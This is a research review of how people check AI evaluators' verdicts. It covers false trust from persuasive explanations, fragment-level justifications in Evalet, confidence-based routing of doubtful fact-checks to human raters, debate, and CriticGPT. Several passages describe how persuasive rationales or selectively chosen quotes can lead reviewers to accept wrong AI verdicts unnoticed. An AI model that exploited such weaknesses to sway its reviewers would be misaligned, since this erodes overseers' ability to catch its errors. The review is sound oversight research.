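Better models may not write more helpful justifications. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a justification helps a reader, in this case a language model, tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers the reader had judged correctly and incorrectly without the justification, so accepting every answer doesn't earn a high score. The most accurate of the seven models tested tended to score lowest, and they lost points mainly on wrong answers. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, which could explain part of this.

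Training a model on people's preferences had a similar effect in one case. The readers had accepted some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems when they saw no justification. Tulu 3.1 8B's justifications exposed 72% of these wrong answers before the training and 60% after it. Adding outside information to justifications, such as the results of a fact-check, improved the scores, but rewriting them in a different style or adding expressions of confidence didn't.

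### The false-trust study

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who cannot check an answer on their own. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, an online platform, and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

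Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's raw reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group saw an argument by DeepSeek-V3 that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against it.

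| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong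 answers than the answer alone did, by 3.8 points.

Even that difference is too small to be more than weak evidence. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 7 points, and somewhat more because each person made several judgments. The 7-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers when given two-sided explanations could also be chance. There is slightly stronger evidence that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more right answers.

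The study gives fairly good evidence that people are poor judges of explanations, so a reviewer's feeling that a rationale was clear is not a good reason to trust the verdict. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than for any other type of explanation, although a different model had written it after the fact. The actual reasoning trace did worst, at 56.5%. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they called it unhelpful.

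The two-sided explanation can also make readers doubt right answers. In one of the paper's examples, the AI answers a calculus problem correctly, and the case against the answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without any evidence that the answer contains them. In the common-sense experiment, arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and barely changed those of wrong ones. Palta and colleagues' participants could already tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the extra doubt made them worse at it.

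### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

A second paper gives a much more favorable result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 80 university students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. All four groups of 20 students saw its answers. One group also saw the model's explanation, another saw an explanation by human experts, and a third saw the probability that the model gave each option.

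| What students saw with the questions | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, fewer than half, compared with 22 of 80 for students who saw only its answers. To correct an answer, a student had to choose the right option, not just reject the AI's. Students who saw explanations also overrode far fewer right answers. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of each other group (p < 0.001), and only they beat the 60% that a student would have scored by copying the AI.

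The other task was a set of visual puzzles in which people infer a pattern's missing panel. Among 100 students, those working alone solved 24.6%, and those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what accompanied it. Here, students shown probabilities corrected 37.5% of wrong answers, the highest rate, while those shown the AI's written explanations corrected 16.2%, the lowest. None of the differences between types of support was statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain. The groups also saw different puzzles and answers from different models.

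In a smaller experiment on the same kind of puzzle, 27 students chose an option, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer, but rose after the explanation.

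### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the students who answered the LSAT questions could check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can compare a sentence of the explanation with the argument it describes. The participants in the false-trust study were chosen because they couldn't do this. In the visual puzzles, readers had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions.

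An explanation that readers can check still doesn't help if they would have found the answer anyway. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics placement test judged answers to competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one. Explanations may help most when a problem is too hard to solve quickly but readers can follow the solution.

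The false-trust study gives this idea some support. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who thought they might find it were 61.0% accurate with the one-sided argument, against 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they couldn't solve it gained less (51.2% against 46.7%), and those who said they knew the solution did slightly worse with the argument (76.9% against 80.0%). But the groups were small, and the results for summaries of the reasoning trace didn't follow the same pattern.

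The explanations also differed in form, which may matter as much. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option and showed students the unedited result, so a student who saw a wrong answer probably also saw a comment on the right one. For the puzzles, they prompted the model to explain only the option it chose as best. Within this paper, then, people corrected the most errors when they saw comments on all the options and the fewest when they saw an argument for only one. This is in the same direction as the false-trust results. Neither paper varied the form of the explanation separately from the difficulty of checking it. Repeating the law-school experiment with explanations of only the chosen answer would help show which matters.

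### From answers to verdicts

All of these experiments with people concern AI answers in general. None showed a reviewer an evaluator's verdict together with its rationale, so how far their results apply to reviewing verdicts is partly guesswork.

Reviewing a verdict is often more like the law-school task. If the rationale for calling a news sentence biased is that it quotes only the government, the reviewer can check this by reading the sentence. A reviewer who wrote the criterion also has more authority over its meaning than any model. But if the output is a long proof or unfamiliar code, the reviewer, like the high-school graduates, may be able to follow the rationale but not tell whether it is true. When a verdict depends on taste, there may be no fact to check, and a persuasive rationale could change the reviewer's standard.

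Error rates also differ, since the AI was wrong half the time in the false-trust study and 40% of the time on the LSAT questions, whereas a good evaluator might be wrong 10% of the time. With AI explanations, the students in the LSAT experiment corrected 47.5% of wrong answers and changed at most 10.8% of right ones to wrong ones. By the formula for accuracy after review, reviewers with those rates would improve an evaluator only if more than about 18% of its verdicts were wrong, and they would lower a 90%-accurate evaluator to about 85%. With the two-sided explanations from the false-trust study, its accuracy would fall to about 66%. People would probably overrule a more reliable evaluator less often, so the real losses should be smaller, but they would also miss more of its errors.

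When an evaluator is accurate, its rationales are probably more useful for finding faults in the criteria than for overruling single verdicts. A reviewer who sees the same odd reading of a criterion in several rationales can reword the criterion and rerun the evaluator on examples with known answers. This test helps keep a persuasive but mistaken rationale from leading to a bad change.

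## Splitting a verdict into parts that can be checked

Comparing rationales to find a misread criterion is slow when each one covers a whole output. One remedy is to have the evaluator return many small verdicts. *SESSE* (2026) splits the verdict by criterion, replacing a judge's overall preference between two answers with votes on narrower questions. It is competitive with specially trained evaluators on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known human preferences. A reviewer can see from the votes which criterion decided the verdict, but not which sentence in an answer did. *Evalet*, a tool by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), splits the verdict by both criterion and passage.

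### From passages to a map

Evalet's users upload a set of outputs and write their criteria. For each output and criterion, a single long prompt takes the evaluator through six steps:

1. Read the whole output and note first impressions. (Without this step, the model often overlooked parts of the text.)
2. Copy out every fragment relevant to the criterion, from a phrase to several sentences.
3. Analyze how each fragment affects the output's quality on that criterion.
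4. Write a short label for what the fragment does, called its function.
5. Rate each function positive or negative.
6. Summarize the analyses in a paragraph about the whole output.

The output's score is the share of its functions rated positive. One fragment can have different functions under different criteria. In the paper's example, a model tells a young child that T cells are "shooting their special microscopic guns". This counts as personification under the engagement criterion and as war imagery under age appropriateness.

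Evalet's evaluator quotes and analyzes the text before rating it, as in Tapwal and colleagues' most stable prompt. Kim and colleagues did not test whether these analyses give the real reasons for the ratings, but when a reason is attached to one sentence, a reader can at least compare the two easily.

A second model then converts each function label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for labels with similar meanings. Standard algorithms use the embeddings to place the functions on a two-dimensional map and group them into clusters, which a language model names. Two fragments with no words in common can appear close together if they serve the same function. Dots mark positive ratings and crosses mark negative ones, so a cluster containing both is a good place to look for inconsistency.

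### Two metaphors with opposite ratings

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented developer, Robin, whose application writes advertisements for 100 products. On the map for "Creativity and Uniqueness", Robin opens a cluster about wordplay and finds mixed ratings. The evaluator rated "Illuminate your next chapter" positive for its metaphor but rated "Calm is just a drop away!" negative, with the explanation that the link between drops and calm was straightforward and expected. It also rated "Get ready to scent your scene!" positive but marked down a pun on turning up the volume of your speakers and your voice, describing it as clever but not very original.

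Robin concludes that the criterion doesn't make clear how to judge wordplay, and that wordplay should have its own criterion. Robin adds several of these fragments to a list of things to ignore and reruns the evaluation. No new points appear near them on the map.

Mixed ratings within a cluster aren't proof of a mistake, since some puns are better than others. With the map, Robin doesn't have to remember one slogan while reading 99 other advertisements, but still has to decide whether the difference in ratings is fair.

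The map could also hide some inconsistencies, because it places fragments by labels that the evaluator wrote. The label for the calm slogan was "Simple product-benefit wordplay with limited originality", while the scent slogan's label began "Original wordplay". These labels already contain the verdicts, so if the evaluator judges two similar puns inconsistently, they might land in different clusters, where nobody would compare them. That didn't happen with these two slogans, and the paper doesn't measure how often it does.

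Consistent mistakes produce clusters of a single color, which a reviewer looking for mixed ratings would skip. The reviewer can still find these mistakes by reading what each cluster is about. When Kim and colleagues ran their method on 210 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, they noticed that the evaluator gave credit for superficial signs of reflection, such as a question the model asked itself and immediately answered.

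### Fragments the evaluator misses

A reviewer can't check the rating of a fragment that the evaluator never extracted. To estimate how many fragments the evaluator misses, Kim and colleagues used 402 machine-written passages from Scarecrow, a dataset in which ten people per passage marked language errors, factual errors and text that was hard to follow. They counted a sentence as containing an error if most of the ten agreed on the type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evaluator throughout the paper, examined each passage in two ways, once by extracting fragments first, as in Evalet, and once by scoring the whole passage from 1 to 5 and then listing the relevant fragments.

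| Measure | Fragments first | Score first |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of error sentences that it extracted) | 0.902 | 0.843 |
| Precision (share of extracted sentences with an error) | 0.607 | 0.615 |
| Word-level overlap with the human markings | 0.543 | 0.414 |

When the evaluator extracted fragments first, it missed about 10% of error sentences, down from about 16%, with almost no loss of precision. But the test measured only whether the evaluator extracted the right sentences, not whether it rated them correctly. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the criteria for each passage covered only the kinds of error that people had found in it.

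Kim and colleagues left out the sentences on which people disagreed, which probably included many of the harder cases. Such disagreement is common. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds in which people marked translation errors overlapped with an F1 of only 0.51, while four language models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against the human markings. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, also found only moderate agreement between models and people, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. So people will sometimes disagree about whether the evaluator missed anything.

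No evaluator can extract a sentence that the output should have contained but didn't. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with reference answers and copies that contained only half of the expected content. Four judges split each answer into claims and checked them against the reference, or applied a rubric to the whole answer. The claim-by-claim method was 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate, because every claim in half an answer can be correct. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, 46.5% when it used the rubric, and 87% when it split the reference instead and looked for each item in the answer. (The last method resembles nugget-based grading, which checks answers against a list of facts they should contain.)

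When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least as well as the rubric. Zhang's comparison isn't entirely even, because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main claim-splitting prompt didn't. On 60 answers that Zhang labeled by a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than the rubric. Still, someone who uses Evalet to review product descriptions should check separately for missing information, such as a safety warning.

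### Ten practitioners and two kinds of justification

The researchers recruited ten people for the *Evalet* user study through online forums at their university, all with experience of projects that used language models. GPT-4o-mini had written 100 short horror stories and 100 social-media advertisements in Korean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evaluated the stories for atmosphere and the advertisements for emotional effect. Each participant reviewed one set with fragment-level justifications and the other with holistic ones, and the researchers balanced the order.

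The fragment version showed a label, a rating and a reason for each fragment. The holistic version showed a score and one paragraph summarizing the same reasons, with the relevant fragments highlighted. Both versions had a map, but each point on the holistic map was a whole output. Because both versions presented the same evaluation, any difference in results should come from the presentation and not from a better evaluator. The drawback is that the holistic version differed from a typical LLM judge, which would form a single overall judgment from the start.

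Participants had 15 minutes with each version to list problems in the outputs and in the evaluations, such as a justification they disagreed with or an inconsistent rating.

| Average per participant | Fragment-level | Holistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the evaluations | 3.40 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Problems found in the outputs | 2.70 | 3.60 | 0.09 |
| Detailed views of outputs | 20.9 | 33.9 | < 0.001 |
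| Confidence in being able to fix the output problems (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| Workload (five NASA-TLX questions) | 4.58 | 4.72 | 0.62 |

The ten participants listed 48% more problems in the evaluations when they had fragments (34, against 23 without). The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 extra problems per person, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

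The total number of problems hardly changed, at 6.1 per person with fragments and 5.9 without. Participants may have used the same 15 minutes to examine the evaluator more closely and the outputs less closely. That would suit someone auditing the evaluator, but not someone who wants to know what is wrong with the stories.

These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody had established which verdicts were wrong, and a mistaken complaint counted as much as a correct one. Establishing which were wrong would be hard for these topics, because whether an advertisement is moving, for example, is largely a matter of taste. Splitting the verdict also gives people more to dispute, since a story with eight rated fragments has eight verdicts, although participants were supposed to list each distinct problem only once.

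The interviews suggest why fragments may have helped. Participants had less text to read for each verdict, and seven of the ten deliberately checked whether the evaluator was consistent. With the holistic version, one person moved on whenever an output scored 100% and the summary seemed sensible, while another didn't trust the justifications enough to read them. The paper concludes that fragments help people calibrate their trust, but that conclusion rests on the interviews, since the survey had no question about trust.

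The confidence result is also weak evidence. The ten participants rated their confidence in having found important problems, in having found most of them and in being able to fix them, separately for outputs and evaluations. With six ratings each from so few people, one difference at p = 0.04 could easily be chance.

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) found a similar pattern with different materials. In the study, 16 people, mostly doctoral students, looked for faults in a model's explanations of its answers about images and in automated scores for those explanations. GPT-5.4 did much of the scoring. In ten minutes, participants flagged 2.44 examples on average with an interactive map and filters, and 1.69 with a spreadsheet-like display (p = 0.04). Workload was nearly identical, and trust in the scores did not differ significantly.

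This supports using maps and filters more than it supports splitting verdicts, because both displays showed the evidence behind each score. The count also combines faults in the explanations with faults in the scores. As in the Evalet study, nobody checked whether the complaints were right.

### Correcting two known faults

In the second part of the Evalet study, participants had ten minutes to correct two faults that the researchers had found and described to them. For the advertisements, they had to make the evaluator approve phrases that encourage a feeling or action, and ignore claims about eco-friendliness. For the horror stories, they had to make it reject explicit descriptions of a character's fear, and ignore vague phrases such as "something was watching me from the darkness". They could reword the criterion or add pieces of text as examples to approve, reject or ignore.

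The researchers then ran each revised criterion on outputs with these faults.

| Share of faulty evaluations corrected | Fragment-level | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Horror stories | 24.9% | 37.7% |

Only five people contributed to each percentage, so the researchers didn't run a significance test. Averaged over the two tasks, the success rate was 51% with fragments and 55% without, which gives no sign that fragments make correction easier.

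The researchers attribute the poor result on horror stories to the size of the fragments. A participant who objected to a few words had to submit the whole fragment, sometimes several sentences, as an example, and the rest of the text could mislead the evaluator. The holistic version let people select just the words they meant. A tool could offer both, using automatic fragments to help people find faults and free selection to let them correct those faults.

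The scoring rule also depended on where fragments began and ended. When the evaluator was supposed to ignore a phrase, the researchers counted the fault as corrected unless a new fragment overlapped the old one by more than half, measured as shared words divided by all the words in either. If the evaluator extracted a six-word fragment again as part of a 20-word one, the overlap would be only 30%. The evaluator would pass the test while still judging the phrase it was meant to ignore.

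The test outputs came only from known faults, so the success rates don't show whether the new criteria made previously correct verdicts wrong. A participant could make the evaluator reject every mention of fear and do well on half the horror test, while wrongly rejecting many good stories.

### Importance and overall impression

Verdicts on the parts still have to combine into a sensible judgment of the whole response. Kim and colleagues tested this on 432 pairs of long responses from RewardBench. In 80.1% of pairs, the fragment method gave the higher score to the response people preferred, compared with 75.5% for a five-point rating. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat (84.2% against 74.1%), and the gain in the safety category was small (84.9% against 83.1%).

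The researchers counted ties as wrong, which may explain some or all of this advantage. Two responses are more likely to get the same score on a five-point scale than the same proportion of positive fragments. The 4.6-point gap amounts to about 20 pairs, so giving half credit for each tie would have closed it if the five-point rating had produced 40 more ties than the fragment method.

The fragment method sometimes failed because it lost the context. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the evaluator flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful. A sentence about stabbing may look dangerous if you don't know that the target is a balloon. A reviewer could spot this mistake at once, but it would be harder to notice in a long technical answer, where the sentence that makes a step safe might be several pages away.

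The score also gives every fragment the same weight. Suppose a medical answer has nine good fragments and one that recommends a fatal dose. It scores 90%, the same as an answer with nine good fragments and one clumsy phrase. If the evaluator divides the dangerous passage into three fragments, the score falls to 75% (9 out of 12), although the answer hasn't changed. Kim and colleagues suggest adding priority ratings, which would give the reviewer another set of judgments to check.

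An explanation can score well on one part and still be wrong overall. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation still got full marks on an automated score that measures how many relevant visual details are mentioned, because it mentioned both animals.

Some qualities can't be judged from a single fragment. The criterion for horror stories, for example, rewarded moments that make readers reconsider earlier events. Such a moment depends on at least two places in the story and everything between them. Participants in the Evalet study said they tended to lose sight of the "bigger picture" with fragments, and they often went back to the tab that showed outputs one at a time. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting the fragment verdicts first, then reading whole outputs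 with their overall scores and justifications. Their study didn't show the two kinds of justification together, so it didn't test whether having both helps people find more errors.

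## Showing reviewers the evidence without the verdict

Both displays in the Evalet study showed reviewers the evaluator's conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when reviewers don't see them. They built an AI rater that checks facts on the web, then showed different parts of its work to different groups of people. People did best with only search results and selected quotes, until they had more practice.

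### An AI rater for facts

The sentences to check came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labeled each of 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the right answer.

The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies out the most relevant quotes, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. In the paper's example, the sentence is about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C, and the quotes give an adult's daily need as 40 mg and the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The quotes must match the search results word for word, so the model can't make them up, although it can still pick an irrelevant quote or a poor source.

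The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded answers in the wrong format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the rater's verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed:

confidence = answers giving the majority verdict / all valid answers

With two possible verdicts, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. If 20 of 33 answers for the strawberry sentence are "Accurate", the verdict is "Accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

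### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single human raters, whom the researchers recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.)

People did better than the AI only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, a method they call confidence-based hybridization. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time and judged about 30 more sentences correctly than the AI alone (p = 0.012). They chose the cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

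### Nine kinds of help

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was helping.

Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results with the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last saw two full fact-checks without confidence scores, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone could search the web, and the groups with help read several warnings that the AI could be wrong.

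The table gives the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The approximate values follow from the overall accuracies and regression results in the paper.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | ≈72% | ≈64% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | ≈45% | 69.8% |
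| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 84% | ≈46% | ≈69% |
| Fact-checks for both verdicts | ≈69% | ≈59% | 64.9% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and not measurably worse when it was wrong. Showing people a pair of opposing fact-checks didn't help in either case.

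Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse than people without help on the cases the AI gets wrong. By this definition, there is strong evidence that raters over-relied on the full fact-check (p < 0.001). Raters who saw only a judgment and a confidence score also over-relied on the AI (p = 0.042). Showing a judgment alone had no significant effect, but the results don't rule out a drop of several points.

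The evidence that quotes are the best form of help is weaker. They were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. Quotes did significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accurate raters, quotes led by 72.4% to 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. Over-reliance on the full fact-check was just as clear with the bonus as without it.

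If the rates in the table stayed the same for other evaluators, people would judge more accurately with evidence alone than with the full fact-check only when more than about a quarter of the AI's verdicts were wrong. With a 90%-accurate evaluator, they would be right about 82% of the time with the full fact-check and 78% with evidence alone. Both are worse than accepting all the evaluator's verdicts, so the case for hiding the verdict depends on first picking out the doubtful cases.

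### Why quotes misled people less

A rater who sees only the two vitamin C figures has to compare them to reach a verdict, but can skip the comparison if "Accurate" and a paragraph of reasons are also shown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

The quotes may also be sound when the verdict is wrong. If the AI finds the right figures but compares them wrongly, a reader who sees its reasoning is exposed to the mistake, while a reader who sees only the quotes can still compare the figures correctly. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified each fact-check by its final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so they can't tell how often this happened.

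Raters seem to have benefited from the AI's selection of quotes, since the full list of search results made little difference. The full list also took them the longest to read. But an AI that selects quotes can influence raters without giving a verdict. If it picked only sources that supported one side, a rater might reach the wrong conclusion and feel that it was their own. Raters showed no sign of this here. When the AI was wrong, they did slightly better with its quotes than without help.

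Showing reviewers the evidence without the verdict suits evaluators that check outputs against outside material. The engineer who wants to flag slanted news sentences could show reviewers the source article, but no quote can settle whether a horror story is frightening.

### What practice changed

The paper's best result came from a further round, in which 264 people saw search results and quotes as they rated the 280 doubtful sentences. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of those sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3% (p = 0.001).

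Some of that gain probably came from practice. Jain and colleagues compared these votes with unassisted votes from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could take part again, a problem they acknowledge. A later round gives a fairer comparison because all its groups, with about 470 people each, worked under the same conditions. In that round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with quotes, so the quotes no longer made a noticeable difference.

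Raters without help had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Some weaker raters may have dropped out, but practice is the more obvious explanation, since many raters had done fact-checking tasks for other teams. Those who saw the full fact-check, including the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, about the same as in the earlier experiment but significantly less often than those without help (p = 0.004). The full fact-check had not become more misleading, but the improvement in raters' unaided work did not carry over when they used it.

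A team that tested the displays once and chose quotes would have kept slowing its raters down considerably after the quotes stopped helping. Choosing the full fact-check because it seemed harmless would have led to worse ratings. Teams could detect such changes by continuing to give raters a random share of sentences without help and comparing the results every few weeks. A tool could also show quotes to newcomers and stop once they improve, although Jain and colleagues didn't test this.

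### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence doesn't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The reported accuracies imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The AI's confidence was above 0.62 on the other 125, so no one checked them, and they make up about three quarters of the mistakes left in the 91.3%-accurate system. Even perfect human raters could have raised the system's accuracy only to about 93.5%.

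Sending every sentence to people would not have solved this. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it was confident about, and ordinary raters would have introduced more errors into those verdicts than they corrected. A better option is to have skilled raters check a random sample of confident verdicts. At that error rate, a sample of 100 would contain seven or eight mistakes, enough to show that there was a problem and perhaps what kind. The raters need to be skilled because most of a weaker rater's disagreements with the AI would be the rater's own errors.

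This kind of confidence measures only how often the model repeats its verdict. An evaluator that misreads a criterion in the same way every time has a confidence of 1. This problem is worse with recent evaluators, which seldom change their verdicts when asked again.

*VERDI* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the steps in the judge's written reasoning, without running the judge again. With GPT-5.4-mini on three tasks, the method flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts for human review, and these included 71% to 88% of the errors. That compares well with Google DeepMind's cutoff, which sent 15% of sentences to people and caught 47% of the errors. But the method still missed some errors, and a person would still have to recognize the ones it flagged.

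The doubtful cases can also go to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) accepted the confident verdicts of Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, and sent the rest to a reasoning judge. With a cutoff fixed in advance, this was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 on 1,610 new pairs, at 41% of the cost. It worked less well on pairs designed to mislead a judge through style and on prose without a reference answer, two cases where a developer would especially want a warning. Having a second judge check the confident verdicts may not help much, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models tended to repeat Jev's confident mistakes.

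A developer can at least limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method for setting cutoffs that formally guarantees such a limit, which a cutoff picked by hand or tuned on a test set does not. The method also has the judge look for more evidence when it is unsure. Guarantees of this type usually assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, and they don't identify which accepted verdicts are wrong.

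### Harder tasks and a newer model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, found much less benefit from combining people with AI. The researchers collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception detection. On the items used to test routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had almost no statistical power to detect it.

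The potential gain was smaller than in the first study, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Confidence was also a poor guide to which items these were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is unfortunate because human and AI errors differed most on two of the three deception datasets. In one of them, people noticed attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

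Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the items on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

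Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts where the AI's confidence was low. This helped with questions about long documents but not with detecting deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive. The study had no group that received only search results and quotes, so it doesn't show whether that help works with a newer model.

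### Evidence beside a verdict, and arguments on both sides

People may also use evidence when the verdict is visible. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check eight claims with a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Everyone saw the model's verdict and confidence and could open two source documents on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

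Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A developer who wants reviewers to read the evidence should probably put it on the same page as the output.

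The explanations didn't significantly increase over-reliance. People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% of the time without one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents protected people from misleading explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because every group had the documents. Participants also chose between using the verdict and doing more research, which is easier than determining the right verdict.

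The poor result for opposing fact-checks in Google DeepMind's experiment may reflect problems with those fact-checks more than with debate in general. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as with any other form of help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a shorter format. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, each in three turns of up to 100 words.

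Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). But the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which left more room for improvement. Participants chose between only two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate seems to help people who start out wrong and can't easily look up the answer, whereas Google DeepMind's raters could search the web.

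### Critiques that point out possible faults

A critique shows the reviewer where to look for a fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI developed CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on code written by ChatGPT and attaches each comment to the relevant lines. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a safe folder. CriticGPT pointed out that the function checked only how the file's path began, so a file in a similarly named folder could also pass.

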